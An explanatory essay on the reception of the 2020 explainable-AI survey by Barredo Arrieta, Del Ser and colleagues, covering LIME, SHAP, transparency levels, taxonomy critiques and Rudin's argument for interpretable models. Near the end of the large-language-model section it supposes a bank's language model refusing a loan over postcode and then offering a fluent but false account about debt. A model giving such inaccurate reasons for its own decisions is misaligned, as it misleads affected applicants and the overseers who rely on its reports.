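# The reception and criticism of Javier Del Ser's taxonomy of explainable AI

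## What the 2020 survey proposed and how it has been used

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with making the workings or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Early AI systems consisted largely of explicit rules that programmers wrote and a person could read. The need for XAI grew with machine learning, in which a computer derives a model from data instead. A deep neural network can have hundreds of layers and many millions of internal values, and nobody can follow by eye how it turns an input into an output. Researchers call such a model a black box, a term they also use for a model whose owner keeps its workings secret.

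By the end of 2019 the field had many methods but little agreement on vocabulary. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2020), a twelve-author survey in the journal *Information Fusion*, proposed a definition of explainable AI and sorted about 400 works into two taxonomies. Javier Del Ser, the corresponding author, is a senior AI researcher at Tecnalia, an applied research centre in the Basque Country, and a distinguished researcher at the University of the Basque Country. Tecnalia (2026) also reports that he has joined ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

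### The refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. An applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €15,000 and started their current job a year ago. The model outputs a 40% chance of repayment, below the bank's 50% cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan. If the model is a black box and the applicant asks why, the loan officer can only repeat the score.

The bank could have avoided the difficulty with an interpretable model, one that people can understand by looking at the model itself. A short list of rules would be enough, such as one that refuses applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income and who have held their job for less than two years. The officer could then give the actual reason for a refusal by reading out the rule. Developers often choose a black box anyway because they assume, though this is disputed, that interpretability reduces accuracy. They then need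 a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is built.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is among the best known of these methods. It works with any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, LIME perturbs the input, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. The steps below apply it to the refused loan, using invented numbers.

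1. Vary the inputs. The program makes up, say, a thousand applicants who resemble the real one: one earns €33,000, another owes €9,000, a third has held the job for four years.
2. Query the model. The program feeds each invented applicant to the black box and records the score.
3. Weight the cases. An invented applicant who is almost identical to the real one counts nearly in full, and one who earns €90,000 hardly counts.
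4. Fit a surrogate model, here a linear formula that imitates the black box near this one applicant. If f(z) is the black box's score for an invented applicant z, g(z) the formula's score and π(z) the weight for closeness, the program picks the formula that makes the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.
5. Read off the weights. Suppose the formula adds one percentage point for each extra €1,000 of income and three for each extra year in the job, and subtracts two for each extra €1,000 of debt.

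The officer can now tell the applicant that, according to the surrogate, paying off €5,000 of debt would raise the score by ten points, to the cut-off. This estimate holds only for incomes and debts close to the applicant's, and only as far as the straight-line formula matches the black box, which may not be linear. The procedure is the same for images, except that the program switches patches of the picture on and off instead of changing incomes and debts.

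*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes how SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the gap between a model's average prediction and the prediction being explained among the inputs. If the average loan applicant scores 65% and a particular applicant scores 40%, SHAP divides the 25-point difference among income, debt and time in the job.

### A definition that depends on the audience

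Barredo Arrieta and colleagues began with a definition by David Gunning of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, who described explainable AI as a set of techniques that let people understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. They found this incomplete, since people also want explanations so they can look for causes, check fairness or judge whether a model will work elsewhere. They turned to a dictionary, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. Which details are useful, and whether they make anything clear, depends on the listener, so the survey defines an explainable AI as one that offers a given audience "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

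The definition has practical consequences in the loan case, where the applicant wants to know what to change, a regulator wants to know whether the model treats groups of applicants alike, and a developer is looking for errors. A list of LIME weights may be enough for the developer but mean little to the applicant. An audience can misunderstand even a very simple model. The survey cites a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw statistical results as probabilities and in 46% when they saw them as natural frequencies ("46 out of 100").

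The survey also matched nine goals of explanation to the audiences that mainly pursue them. Regulators and the people affected by a decision pursue fairness and privacy, while domain experts and data scientists pursue transferability, the reuse of a model or its lessons in a new setting. In the literature it reviewed, the most common goal by far was informativeness, which means giving people information about the model's inner relations. Only a small share of the works had trust as their stated purpose, and only one dealt with privacy.

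The definition does not include a test for whether an explanation has succeeded. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge this. They consider clarity hard to measure objectively and leave the research community to design metrics once it has agreed on the concept.

### Levels of transparency and kinds of explanation

The survey's basic division is between models that people can understand as they stand, which it calls transparent, and models that need a post-hoc explanation. It takes three levels of transparency from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton and treats them as nested.

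A model is simulatable if a person can think it through as a whole. It is decomposable if a person can understand every input, parameter and calculation without extra tools. It is algorithmically transparent if a person can understand how it gets from input to output and can explore that process fully by mathematical analysis. Every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

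A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, can sit at any of the three levels. With four questions about income and debt, the loan officer can work out the answer on paper. With four hundred, the officer can still check any single question but can't hold the whole tree in mind. If the tree grows further and its questions combine the inputs in complicated ways, the officer can analyse it only with mathematical tools. The level therefore depends on the model's size and how easy its inputs are to understand, as well as on its type. The survey lists six families as transparent: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods, rule-based learners, generalized additive models and Bayesian models. Neural networks, support vector machines and ensembles of many trees fail at all three levels, even though each tree in an ensemble is transparent on its own.

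For models that fail, the survey distinguishes six kinds of post-hoc explanation. The loan illustrations in the table are additions.

| Kind | What the audience receives | For the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | Words or symbols that describe how the model works | A sentence that names debt as the main obstacle |
| Visual explanation | A picture of the model's behaviour | A curve of the score against the amount owed |
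| Local explanation | An account of one part of the model's behaviour | An account that holds for similar applicants |
| Explanation by example | Representative cases from the data | Past applicants with nearly the same score |
| Explanation by simplification | A surrogate model of lower complexity | A short decision tree that imitates the bank's model |
| Feature relevance | A score for each input's influence on the output | A ranking of debt, income and time in the job |

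A method can belong to more than one category. The survey places LIME under both simplification and local explanation, because LIME's surrogate model is simple and applies only to cases close to the one being explained. It places SHAP under feature relevance.

### Two taxonomies

The first taxonomy covers machine learning in general. It separates transparent models from post-hoc methods, then divides the post-hoc methods into those that work with any model and those that suit only one type. It divides the model-specific methods again into those for "shallow" models, such as tree ensembles and support vector machines, and those for deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. The final branches are kinds of explanation, so readers can start with their type of model and find a list of papers on the kind of explanation they want.

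Sorting the literature this way also showed which methods researchers favored. Among methods that work with any model, rule extraction dominated. For neural networks, researchers had increasingly turned to feature relevance, because each added layer makes a network harder to simplify. The survey found no work on explaining support vector machines from after 2017, and suggested that attention may have shifted to deep learning.

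The second taxonomy covers only deep learning and extends an earlier scheme by Leilani Gilpin and colleagues, which classified methods by what they explain about a network. Some methods explain how a network processes a particular input, others explain what information the network holds, and a third group consists of networks designed to be easier to interpret. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues compare the choice between the first two kinds to debugging, where a programmer sometimes needs the record of what a program did and sometimes the data it stored. The second taxonomy groups together methods that highlight the influential parts of an input, whereas the first separates those for image networks from those for networks that handle sequences such as text.

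### Explanation and responsible AI

The last part of the survey discusses what it calls responsible AI, the use of AI in real organisations under principles that include fairness, privacy and accountability. The survey makes the "firm claim" that explainable AI "does not suffice on its own" for this.

Credit scoring is one of the 2020 survey's examples. A bank can remove race from its data and still discriminate by race, because an applicant's postcode may carry much the same information. An explanation that shows the weight of the postcode can help the bank's staff find the problem, but to correct it they have to change the data, the training or the approval thresholds. An explanation that reveals enough about a model may also expose private data or trade secrets, or help an attacker work out which small change to an input will flip the output.

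The 2020 survey notes that 28 of the 32 published sets of AI principles in one review include explainability, and that 26 of those 28 also mention fairness. It has less to report on how organisations put such principles into practice. Its recommendations draw on a method from the telecommunications company Telefónica, where two of its authors worked. They are staff training, a questionnaire about a system's possible impacts, technical tools for explanation and fairness, and clearly assigned responsibilities. The survey favours relying on employees to act responsibly and keeping review committees for important cases, arguing that companies need to move fast.

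### Uptake

In 2026, Tecnalia's research portal showed 9,856 citations for the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, based on the academic database Scopus. This count measures use rather than agreement, since an author may cite a survey to adopt its definition, to reject it, or just to point readers to background. *ExplAIner* (2026), a paper on a query language for explaining classifiers, cites the survey six years after its publication. Del Ser and two of his co-authors on the survey also co-wrote a sequel with the same main title, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2023).

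Later authors seldom adopt the whole 2020 survey, and they differ in which parts they use. Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*, use its list of seven principles for responsible AI: explainability, fairness, privacy, accountability, ethics, transparency, and security and safety. They also draw on its account of the purpose of responsible AI, but they present the list as one of several that exist. In their own analysis, trustworthiness is the overall aim and responsibility is a condition of it, whereas they read the 2020 survey as treating trust as one goal of explainability.

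Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) also adapt the survey's idea of an audience in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, basing their types of user partly on it. They argue that what a person needs from an explanation depends more on expertise than on role, so they replace managers, regulators and affected users with domain experts, data analysts and data scientists. In their scheme, the loan officer would be a domain expert, someone who knows about lending but little about machine learning. The refused applicant has no obvious place in it. They take their definition of explainability from two works of 2018 rather than from the survey.

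Of the survey's proposals, its categories have most clearly influenced later work. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) notes that a later taxonomy by Minh and colleagues largely matches the survey's, and he uses two of the survey's categories in his own.

Later use of the three levels of transparency is weak evidence of the survey's influence, because the survey took them from Lipton and later writers often do the same. Billa and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, sort their models by these levels and credit Lipton and a work by Molnar and colleagues. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) also takes its transparency scheme from Lipton.

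## Whether the definition and the categories hold up

### A clear but false reason

In a glossary of the field's terms, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues follow earlier work in describing an explanation as "both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans". Their final, audience-based definition, a few pages later, keeps only the comprehensibility requirement.

In the example of the refused loan, suppose the bank's model turned the applicant down mainly because of their postcode, but the explanation method gave debt as the cause. The applicant would understand this explanation at once and know what to do about it, but they could pay off the whole €15,000 and still be refused because of their postcode.

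Whether the false reason satisfies the definition depends on how one reads "make its functioning clear". On a strict reading, the phrase requires accuracy, since nobody can make a model's functioning clear by describing something the model did not do, but on a loose reading the audience only has to come away with a clear picture. Another passage supports the loose reading, because in it Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count "any means to reduce the complexity of the model" as an approach to explainable AI and add that the size of the reduction will correspond to how explainable the result is. By that measure, a one-line false explanation would rate well because it reduces the complexity so much.

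This objection is an inference from the survey's wording, but critics have made a closely related point about the whole field. Francisco Herrera, the last-named author of the 2020 survey, reviewed several of these critics in *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, the paper he discusses most, distinguishes explanations, which are the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which are good reasons for it. It objects to fitting explanations to human intuition, because an intuitive account may not be faithful to the model. In the loan case, the postcode would be the explanation and the debt only a justification.

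The survey gives a partial answer in a later discussion of performance and interpretability, where it describes an "approximation dilemma". An explanation must be approximate enough to suit its audience, but it must also represent the model without oversimplifying its essential features. A reason that leaves out the postcode breaks this rule. However, the rule is not part of the definition, and the survey does not specify how much simplification is too much.

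Requiring explanations to be completely true would be too strict. A surrogate model is useful only because it is simpler than the original, so it will be wrong somewhere. The philosopher John Zerilli, whose argument Herrera also reports, thinks the field is broadly right to put interpretability ahead of completeness and even realism. He thinks a good-enough explanation should suffice unless there is an urgent need for a deeper one. Philosophers disagree about how false an explanation can be and still give understanding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto that Del Ser and Herrera co-wrote, sets out three positions: that only true explanations give understanding, that distorted or even false ones can give it too, and that some but not all parts of an explanation may be false. It reports no consensus on which position suits AI.

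The loan case suggests that how much error is tolerable depends on what the audience will do with the explanation. A developer can check a rough surrogate against the model, but the applicant has no access to the model and may spend money based on what the bank tells them. The survey's definition starts from the audience and could easily have included tolerable error, but it ties only clarity to the audience.

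Other definitions differ on whether to specify an audience. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), define an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms people can understand, without naming a particular audience. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) defines explainability as reasoning applied to transparent insights into a model, with background knowledge and in a specific context, that produces understanding in a selected group. Longo and colleagues cite the 2020 survey's definition as one attempt among several. They note that some researchers consider the search for definitions futile, but they favour continuing it by comparing existing usages against agreed criteria.

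### Testing clarity on people

If an explanation must be clear to its audience, researchers have to test whether it is. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues proposed no metrics for this, but they listed what such metrics should cover: how good, useful and satisfying an explanation is, whether it improves the audience's mental picture of the model, and how it affects people's performance, trust and reliance. They also noted that some approaches are easier to measure than others. Researchers can count how many parameters were removed from a simplified model, but they have no comparable count for visual or written explanations.

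Nauta and colleagues examined how researchers evaluated explanation methods. They searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 606 candidates. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work, 361 remained, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. Of these 312, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. Some 58% included quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Researchers recruited domain experts in only 23% of the papers with user studies, or about one in twenty of all the papers that introduced a method. Quantitative evaluation became somewhat more common over the period, while the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

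The same review divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. The right-hand column of the table, which is not part of the review, applies them to the refused loan.

| Property | What it concerns | A good explanation of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Faithfulness to the model | Names debt only if debt lowered the score |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | Leaves out no input that mattered |
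| Consistency | Same explanation for identical inputs | Stays the same when the bank runs the method again |
| Continuity | Similar explanations for similar inputs | Hardly changes if the applicant earns €100 more |
| Contrastivity | Comparison with other outcomes | Shows why the bank refused instead of approving |
| Covariate complexity | How understandable the features are | Uses income and debt, not obscure combinations of them |
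| Compactness | Size | Lists three reasons, not forty |
| Composition | Format and organisation | Puts the reasons in a readable order |
| Confidence | Information about certainty | Indicates how sure the model was |
| Context | Relevance to the user's needs | Tells the applicant what they could change |
| Coherence | Agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs | Makes sense to someone who knows about lending |
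| Controllability | How far the user can interact with it | Lets the applicant try a smaller loan |

The false reason about debt does well on most of this list because it is short, uses a familiar feature and fits what people believe about lending. It fails on correctness, and on completeness because it omits the postcode. Nauta and colleagues warn against confusing coherence with correctness, because an explanation that looks reasonable may not reflect what the model did. Conversely, if a model has learned nonsense from bad data, a faithful explanation will look absurd, and a user may wrongly blame the explanation rather than the model.

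Researchers had mostly measured properties that could not expose a false reason of this kind. The papers in the review most often evaluated coherence and output-completeness, which is how well an explanation accounts for the model's outputs. A surrogate can reproduce every refusal by the bank's model while relying on different inputs, for example if debt and postcode are correlated in the data. Of the papers with quantitative evaluation, 73 tested only one property, often coherence.

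A more recent count gives a much lower figure for tests with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned something like "user evaluation" or "human feedback" and excluded 16 as off topic. They found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

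The 0.7% figure is better read as a minimum. The filter required a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before one from a short list that included "test", "trial", "feedback" and "interview" but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". The researchers did not read the roughly 18,000 papers that the filter removed. They argue that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would still be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues, who read every paper in their smaller collection, found 22%. The two collections differ a great deal, since theirs holds new methods from selective conferences and the other covers almost the entire literature, but the gap is too large to treat 0.7% as a good estimate.

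Another result from Suh and colleagues does not depend on the filter's reach. Of the 237 relevant papers that used the language of human evaluation, 109 (46%) contained no evaluation with people. Some authors considered their method explainable by design, and others thought it was enough to have trained a system on data from humans. The studies that were done were often weak. Thirteen papers did not report the number of participants, some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to test tools meant for doctors or pilots. In many, the test was to ask people whether they found the output explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse alternative.

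Not every paper on explainable AI needs its own user study. *Dear XAI Community*, as Herrera reports, argues that conceptual analysis can settle what counts as an explanation, and that people are needed to find out which explanations are good for whom. Formal tests may then be enough for a type of explanation that has already done well with users. Some researchers quoted by Nauta and colleagues warn that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over methods that follow the model more closely.

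This both supports and weakens the 2020 definition. Nobody can confirm that an explanation is clear to loan applicants without asking some of them. But the reason about debt would have passed a study that asked applicants only how clear they found it. The definition calls for testing whether the audience understands an explanation, but not for the separate test of whether the explanation matches the model.

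### Categories that overlap

The survey's categories need a different test, based on whether they help people find their way around the field. Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that presented or discussed taxonomies of explanation methods, though he did not intend the selection as a systematic review. He found four ways of building a taxonomy, each useful to different readers. The column on LIME applies his descriptions to that method.

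| Approach | Basis for sorting | Where LIME would go | Readers it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning-based | How a method extracts information from a model | Local perturbations | Developers of new methods |
| Result-based | What the method produces | Surrogate models and feature importance | People choosing a method for an application |
| Conceptual | Separate dimensions, such as whether a method explains one prediction or the whole model | Post-hoc, for any model, local | People who want a solid overview of the field |
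| Mixed | Elements of the other three | Simplification, feature relevance, visual and local explanation | Newcomers |

Speith put the 2020 survey in the mixed group with three later papers. He thought the mixed approach was best for newcomers to the field because it combines the most important distinctions. He singled out the survey and the taxonomy by Minh and colleagues for the large number of methods they present.

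He also advised treating mixed taxonomies with caution. Their lowest level usually shows simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side. LIME fits all four categories, although the layout suggests that a method belongs in exactly one. It simplifies the model, covers a single case, ranks the inputs by weight and, for images, displays the patches that mattered. The categories overlap because they describe different things. "Local" refers to how much of the model an explanation covers, "visual" to its format, and "simplification" to how the method works.

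This criticism applies more to the survey's diagrams than to its text. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues assign LIME to two categories and acknowledge that many methods can belong to different branches "depending on the angle the method is looked at", although Speith credits only Minh and colleagues with openly admitting such overlaps. Still, newcomers, the survey's main intended readers, could easily miss these overlaps if they rely on the diagrams.

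Comparing several taxonomies can make the confusion worse. Speith found LIME under "surrogate model", "explanation by simplification" and "feature importance" in three different papers. The first two labels mean the same thing, but a reader would have to know that already. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the model to reach another decision, appeared as local explanations in one paper and as explanations by example in another.

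Speith also objects to the word "transparent". A deep neural network is transparent in the ordinary sense to someone who can see all its internal values, but that person almost certainly does not understand it. Speith therefore prefers "ante-hoc explainable" for models that need no separate explanation. The survey's use of "transparent" is not wrong outright, because it defines a transparent model as one that is understandable by itself, but readers from law or the social sciences may still assume the ordinary meaning.

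The survey's account of linear models raises a more serious difficulty. According to the survey, linear and logistic regression clearly meet the conditions for transparency, but an audience of non-experts may still need post-hoc explanation, mainly visualisation. Which side of the survey's main division such a model falls on therefore depends on the audience. Yet the survey's summary table lists post-hoc analysis as "Not needed" for all six transparent families, without mentioning the audience.

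Logistic regression shows how much help a lay reader might need. The model adds up weighted inputs to produce the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. Suppose each €1,000 of debt lowers this total by 0.09. Paying off €5,000 then raises it by 0.45, which multiplies the odds by about 1.57. An applicant with a 40% chance of repayment moves to about 51% and gets the loan, while someone at 90% moves only to about 93%. An expert can read all this from one coefficient, but most applicants could not, even with the whole model in front of them.

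Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy with a separate dimension for each question, such as how a method functions, what it produces and in what format. A method can have several entries in most dimensions. The second is a searchable database of methods classified this way. Nauta and colleagues have built a similar website, where readers can filter their 312 papers by type of data, explanation, task and model. The third is a set of decision trees that lead users through questions about their needs to a suitable method, with different trees for different fields.

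Speith also suggests that fidelity could become a separate dimension, because post-hoc explanations do not necessarily represent what happens inside a model, and the need for faithful explanations rises with the stakes. This would add to the categories the accuracy condition that the survey's definition lacks. Methods would be harder to classify by fidelity than by the other dimensions, because fidelity has to be measured, while a label such as "visual" is clear from a method's output.

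### Later revisions and large language models

In the 2023 sequel to the survey, Ali and colleagues reviewed 410 articles from 2016 to 2022 and arranged the field along four axes: explaining the data, explaining the model, post-hoc explanation, and assessing explanations. Explanation now starts with the data, before training, and evaluation has its own axis, whereas the 2020 survey treated evaluation as future work.

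The sequel also makes the division between transparent models and black boxes less strict by adding a class of "gray-box" models, which users can interpret to some degree if they are designed carefully. Its examples are Bayesian networks and fuzzy rule-based systems, whose rules use imprecise terms such as "high debt". The 2020 survey had classified both as transparent. The new class fits better with the earlier admission that understanding comes in degrees, but it still leaves open whose understanding determines the degree.

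Giving evaluation its own axis did not solve the problem. Ali and colleagues say that what makes an explanation acceptable is still unresolved, and they list evaluation against a ground truth among the open challenges. A ground truth here is a known correct explanation to compare with a method's output, and no one has one for most black boxes.

Longo and colleagues, a wider group of nineteen authors, reached similar conclusions. The group included Speith, who had criticized the survey's categories, and two of the people who drew them up. Their manifesto lists 27 problems in nine groups, one of which concerns evaluation. They report that there is no gold standard for a good explanation, that many methods lack user studies, and that existing user studies often have unrepresentative samples and are hard to reproduce. They note some progress, including Quantus, a software toolkit with more than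 30 evaluation metrics, and a set of test images with known correct explanations. They also propose supplementing human participants with simulated ones. This could make experiments cheaper, but simulated participants can reveal only the assumptions about how people think that are already in their design or training data.

The manifesto's first group of problems concerns new types of AI, including large language models, which generate text. Neither the sequel nor the manifesto extends the 2020 categories to these systems. Ali and colleagues restricted their summary of techniques to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Longo and colleagues wrote in 2023 that explanation methods had mostly dealt with classification and regression, the prediction of categories and numbers, and that generative models would require completely new approaches. Generative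 models are so large that existing methods are hard to run on them, and a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated features. Longo and colleagues saw promise in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the procedures a network has learned, but its successes at that time came from small models and toy problems.

The old scheme still partly works for language models. A model's written account of its reasons would count as a text explanation, one of the survey's six kinds. But if a bank used a language model that turned down a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and then asked it why, the bank might well receive a fluent paragraph about the applicant's debts. That paragraph would fit the category because it consists of words, and it would meet the definition if those words were clear to the applicant, so neither test would help the bank discover that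 the postcode had decided the case.

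## Rudin's case for interpretable models and the fidelity of explanations

A bank that scores loans with a short list of rules avoids this problem, because the rule the officer reads out is the one that decided the case. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use such models for decisions that can seriously harm people. The preprint came out in November 2018, before the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, so it challenges post-hoc explanation in general and is not a response to their taxonomies. They cite it twice, under two versions of its title.

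Rudin argues that with well-structured data, an interpretable model can usually match the accuracy of a black box, and that a post-hoc explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it. An organisation that uses a black box and explains it afterwards therefore risks giving people false reasons without gaining accuracy.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about accuracy. If the bank loses nothing by using rules, even a small risk of false reasons counts against the black box. If rules lead to more bad loans and more wrongful refusals, the bank has to weigh those errors against the harm of false reasons.

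### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for income, debt and time in the job. She reports that when such data is well prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short rule list.

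Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that included free-text trouble tickets and accounting data on cables dating back to the 1890s. When the data were held constant, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained far more by interpreting its results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it. Its most accurate models used only a few meaningful features.

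Rudin writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, despite having worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, but she allows that some may exist. This is evidence from experience, not a systematic comparison. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, went further, telling readers they can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even for deep neural networks, though they acknowledged that deep learning leads in computer vision. Text and images don't come as tables of meaningful features, so the argument about structured data is no reason to expect a rule list to do the work of a large language model.

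Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept Rudin's point about structured data, calling it "perfectly stated". They still see a trade-off for problems where the function to be learned is complex, the data cover a wide range of values and there are enough data to train a complex model. That position is compatible with most of what Rudin says. But in the survey's introduction and its discussion of deep learning, they state that a trade-off exists without mentioning these conditions.

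The survey also draws the trade-off as a chart, which is harder to defend. DARPA had published a similar chart when it invited proposals for its explainable AI programme. Rudin calls that chart fictional, and it has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe their own chart as tentative and inspired by David Gunning's work for DARPA. They add an area to show where explanation methods might improve the trade-off. For post-hoc methods, this conflicts with their own terminology. They write that a model's interpretability comes from its design, but an explanation added after training does not change the design.

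### Three rules against a secret score

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and the company keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a rule list that predicts arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
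2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin describes this model as using only age and past crimes, although its first rule also uses sex. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives.

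An algorithm called CORELS found the rules. It looks for the list with the lowest total when the share of past cases the list gets wrong is added to a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a three-rule list that gets 34% of cases wrong has a total of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that cut the errors to 33.5% would raise the total to 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375, so the algorithm would leave it out. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

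The form for a short model is also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and their mistakes are independent, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

The comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin notes that it would be interpretable, according to its documentation, if the company published it. The case suggests that courts need not accept a secret formula for the sake of accuracy. Rudin's evidence on complex models comes from other studies, in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

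### Right answer, wrong reason

Rudin writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong," because an explanation completely faithful to the black box would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the black box. If a surrogate model used to explain a bank's model agreed with it on 90% of decisions, 100 out of 1,000 applicants would get reasons for a decision that the bank's model did not make. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such explanations, or the black box they explain.

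The bank could catch those 100 cases by running both models and withholding the explanation whenever they disagree. But the two models can produce the same decision from different factors, and this is the more serious part of Rudin's objection.

Rudin imagines a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data she has worked with. A surrogate that uses race could therefore reproduce most of the predictions and wrongly attribute a black defendant's prediction to race, even though the black box never used it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in its own model and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She thinks COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Explanations can also hide real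 unfairness. Rudin would rather call surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Rudin's claim that every explanation must be wrong depends on her definition of an explanation as a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. A statement about a single decision doesn't have to do that. For example, the statement "With this postcode, the model would have refused you whatever your income and debts" could be exactly true and still be far shorter than the model.

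Some researchers produce explanations of this form. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a logic-based method that looks for a set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. No input can be removed from the set without losing the guarantee. If the model is represented in logic, the guarantee can cover every possible case. Rudin's claim therefore holds for surrogates that don't fully copy the model, but not for every post-hoc explanation.

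A true explanation may still be useless. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heat maps of the regions that a neural network relied on, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so even if they correctly show which regions the network used, they don't explain why it would choose one label over the other.

Peters's *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) defends incomplete explanations in reply to another critic, Koskinen. Peters argues that explainable AI can provide public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in science done entirely by humans. His subject is trust in AI-based science, where other researchers can retest a conclusion. The argument is weaker in the loan case because a refused applicant usually can't retest the decision.

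### When SHAP gives the deciding input a zero

The most exact evidence on fidelity concerns SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. Létoffé and colleagues use models so small that a reader can check the scores by hand. One has two inputs, labelled A and B here, each either 0 or 1.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the case to explain) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
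| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the case to explain, A settles the matter. As long as A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is. SHAP nevertheless gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.25. It arrives at these scores by revealing the inputs in every possible order and averaging how much each one moves the expected output:

1. Before any input is known, the expected output is the average of the four rows, 0.75.
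2. If A comes first, the average of the rows with A = 1 is 1, so A adds 0.25. B then adds nothing.
3. If B comes first, the average of the rows with B = 1 is 1.25, so B adds 0.5. A then brings the figure down to 1, a change of −0.25.
4. Over the two orders, A's contributions of 0.25 and −0.25 average 0, while B's contributions of 0 and 0.5 average 0.25.

In another of their examples, with three inputs, the only input that matters again scores 0, while the two irrelevant ones score about 0.08 and −0.5.

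SHAP software usually estimates its scores because calculating them exactly takes too long. These scores are exact, however, so estimation did not cause the fault. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) likewise attributes the problem to the theory behind the scores.

The scores correctly describe how the average output changes as the inputs become known, but they mislead anyone who reads them as a ranking of what decided this case, as a loan officer probably would. An officer who saw a zero beside the postcode would tell the applicant that the postcode had played no part. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues suggest using SHAP to help uncover hidden correlations that could cause discrimination, and a zero for the deciding input would be especially damaging there. The examples prove that such errors can happen, but they don't show how often they happen with real models and data.

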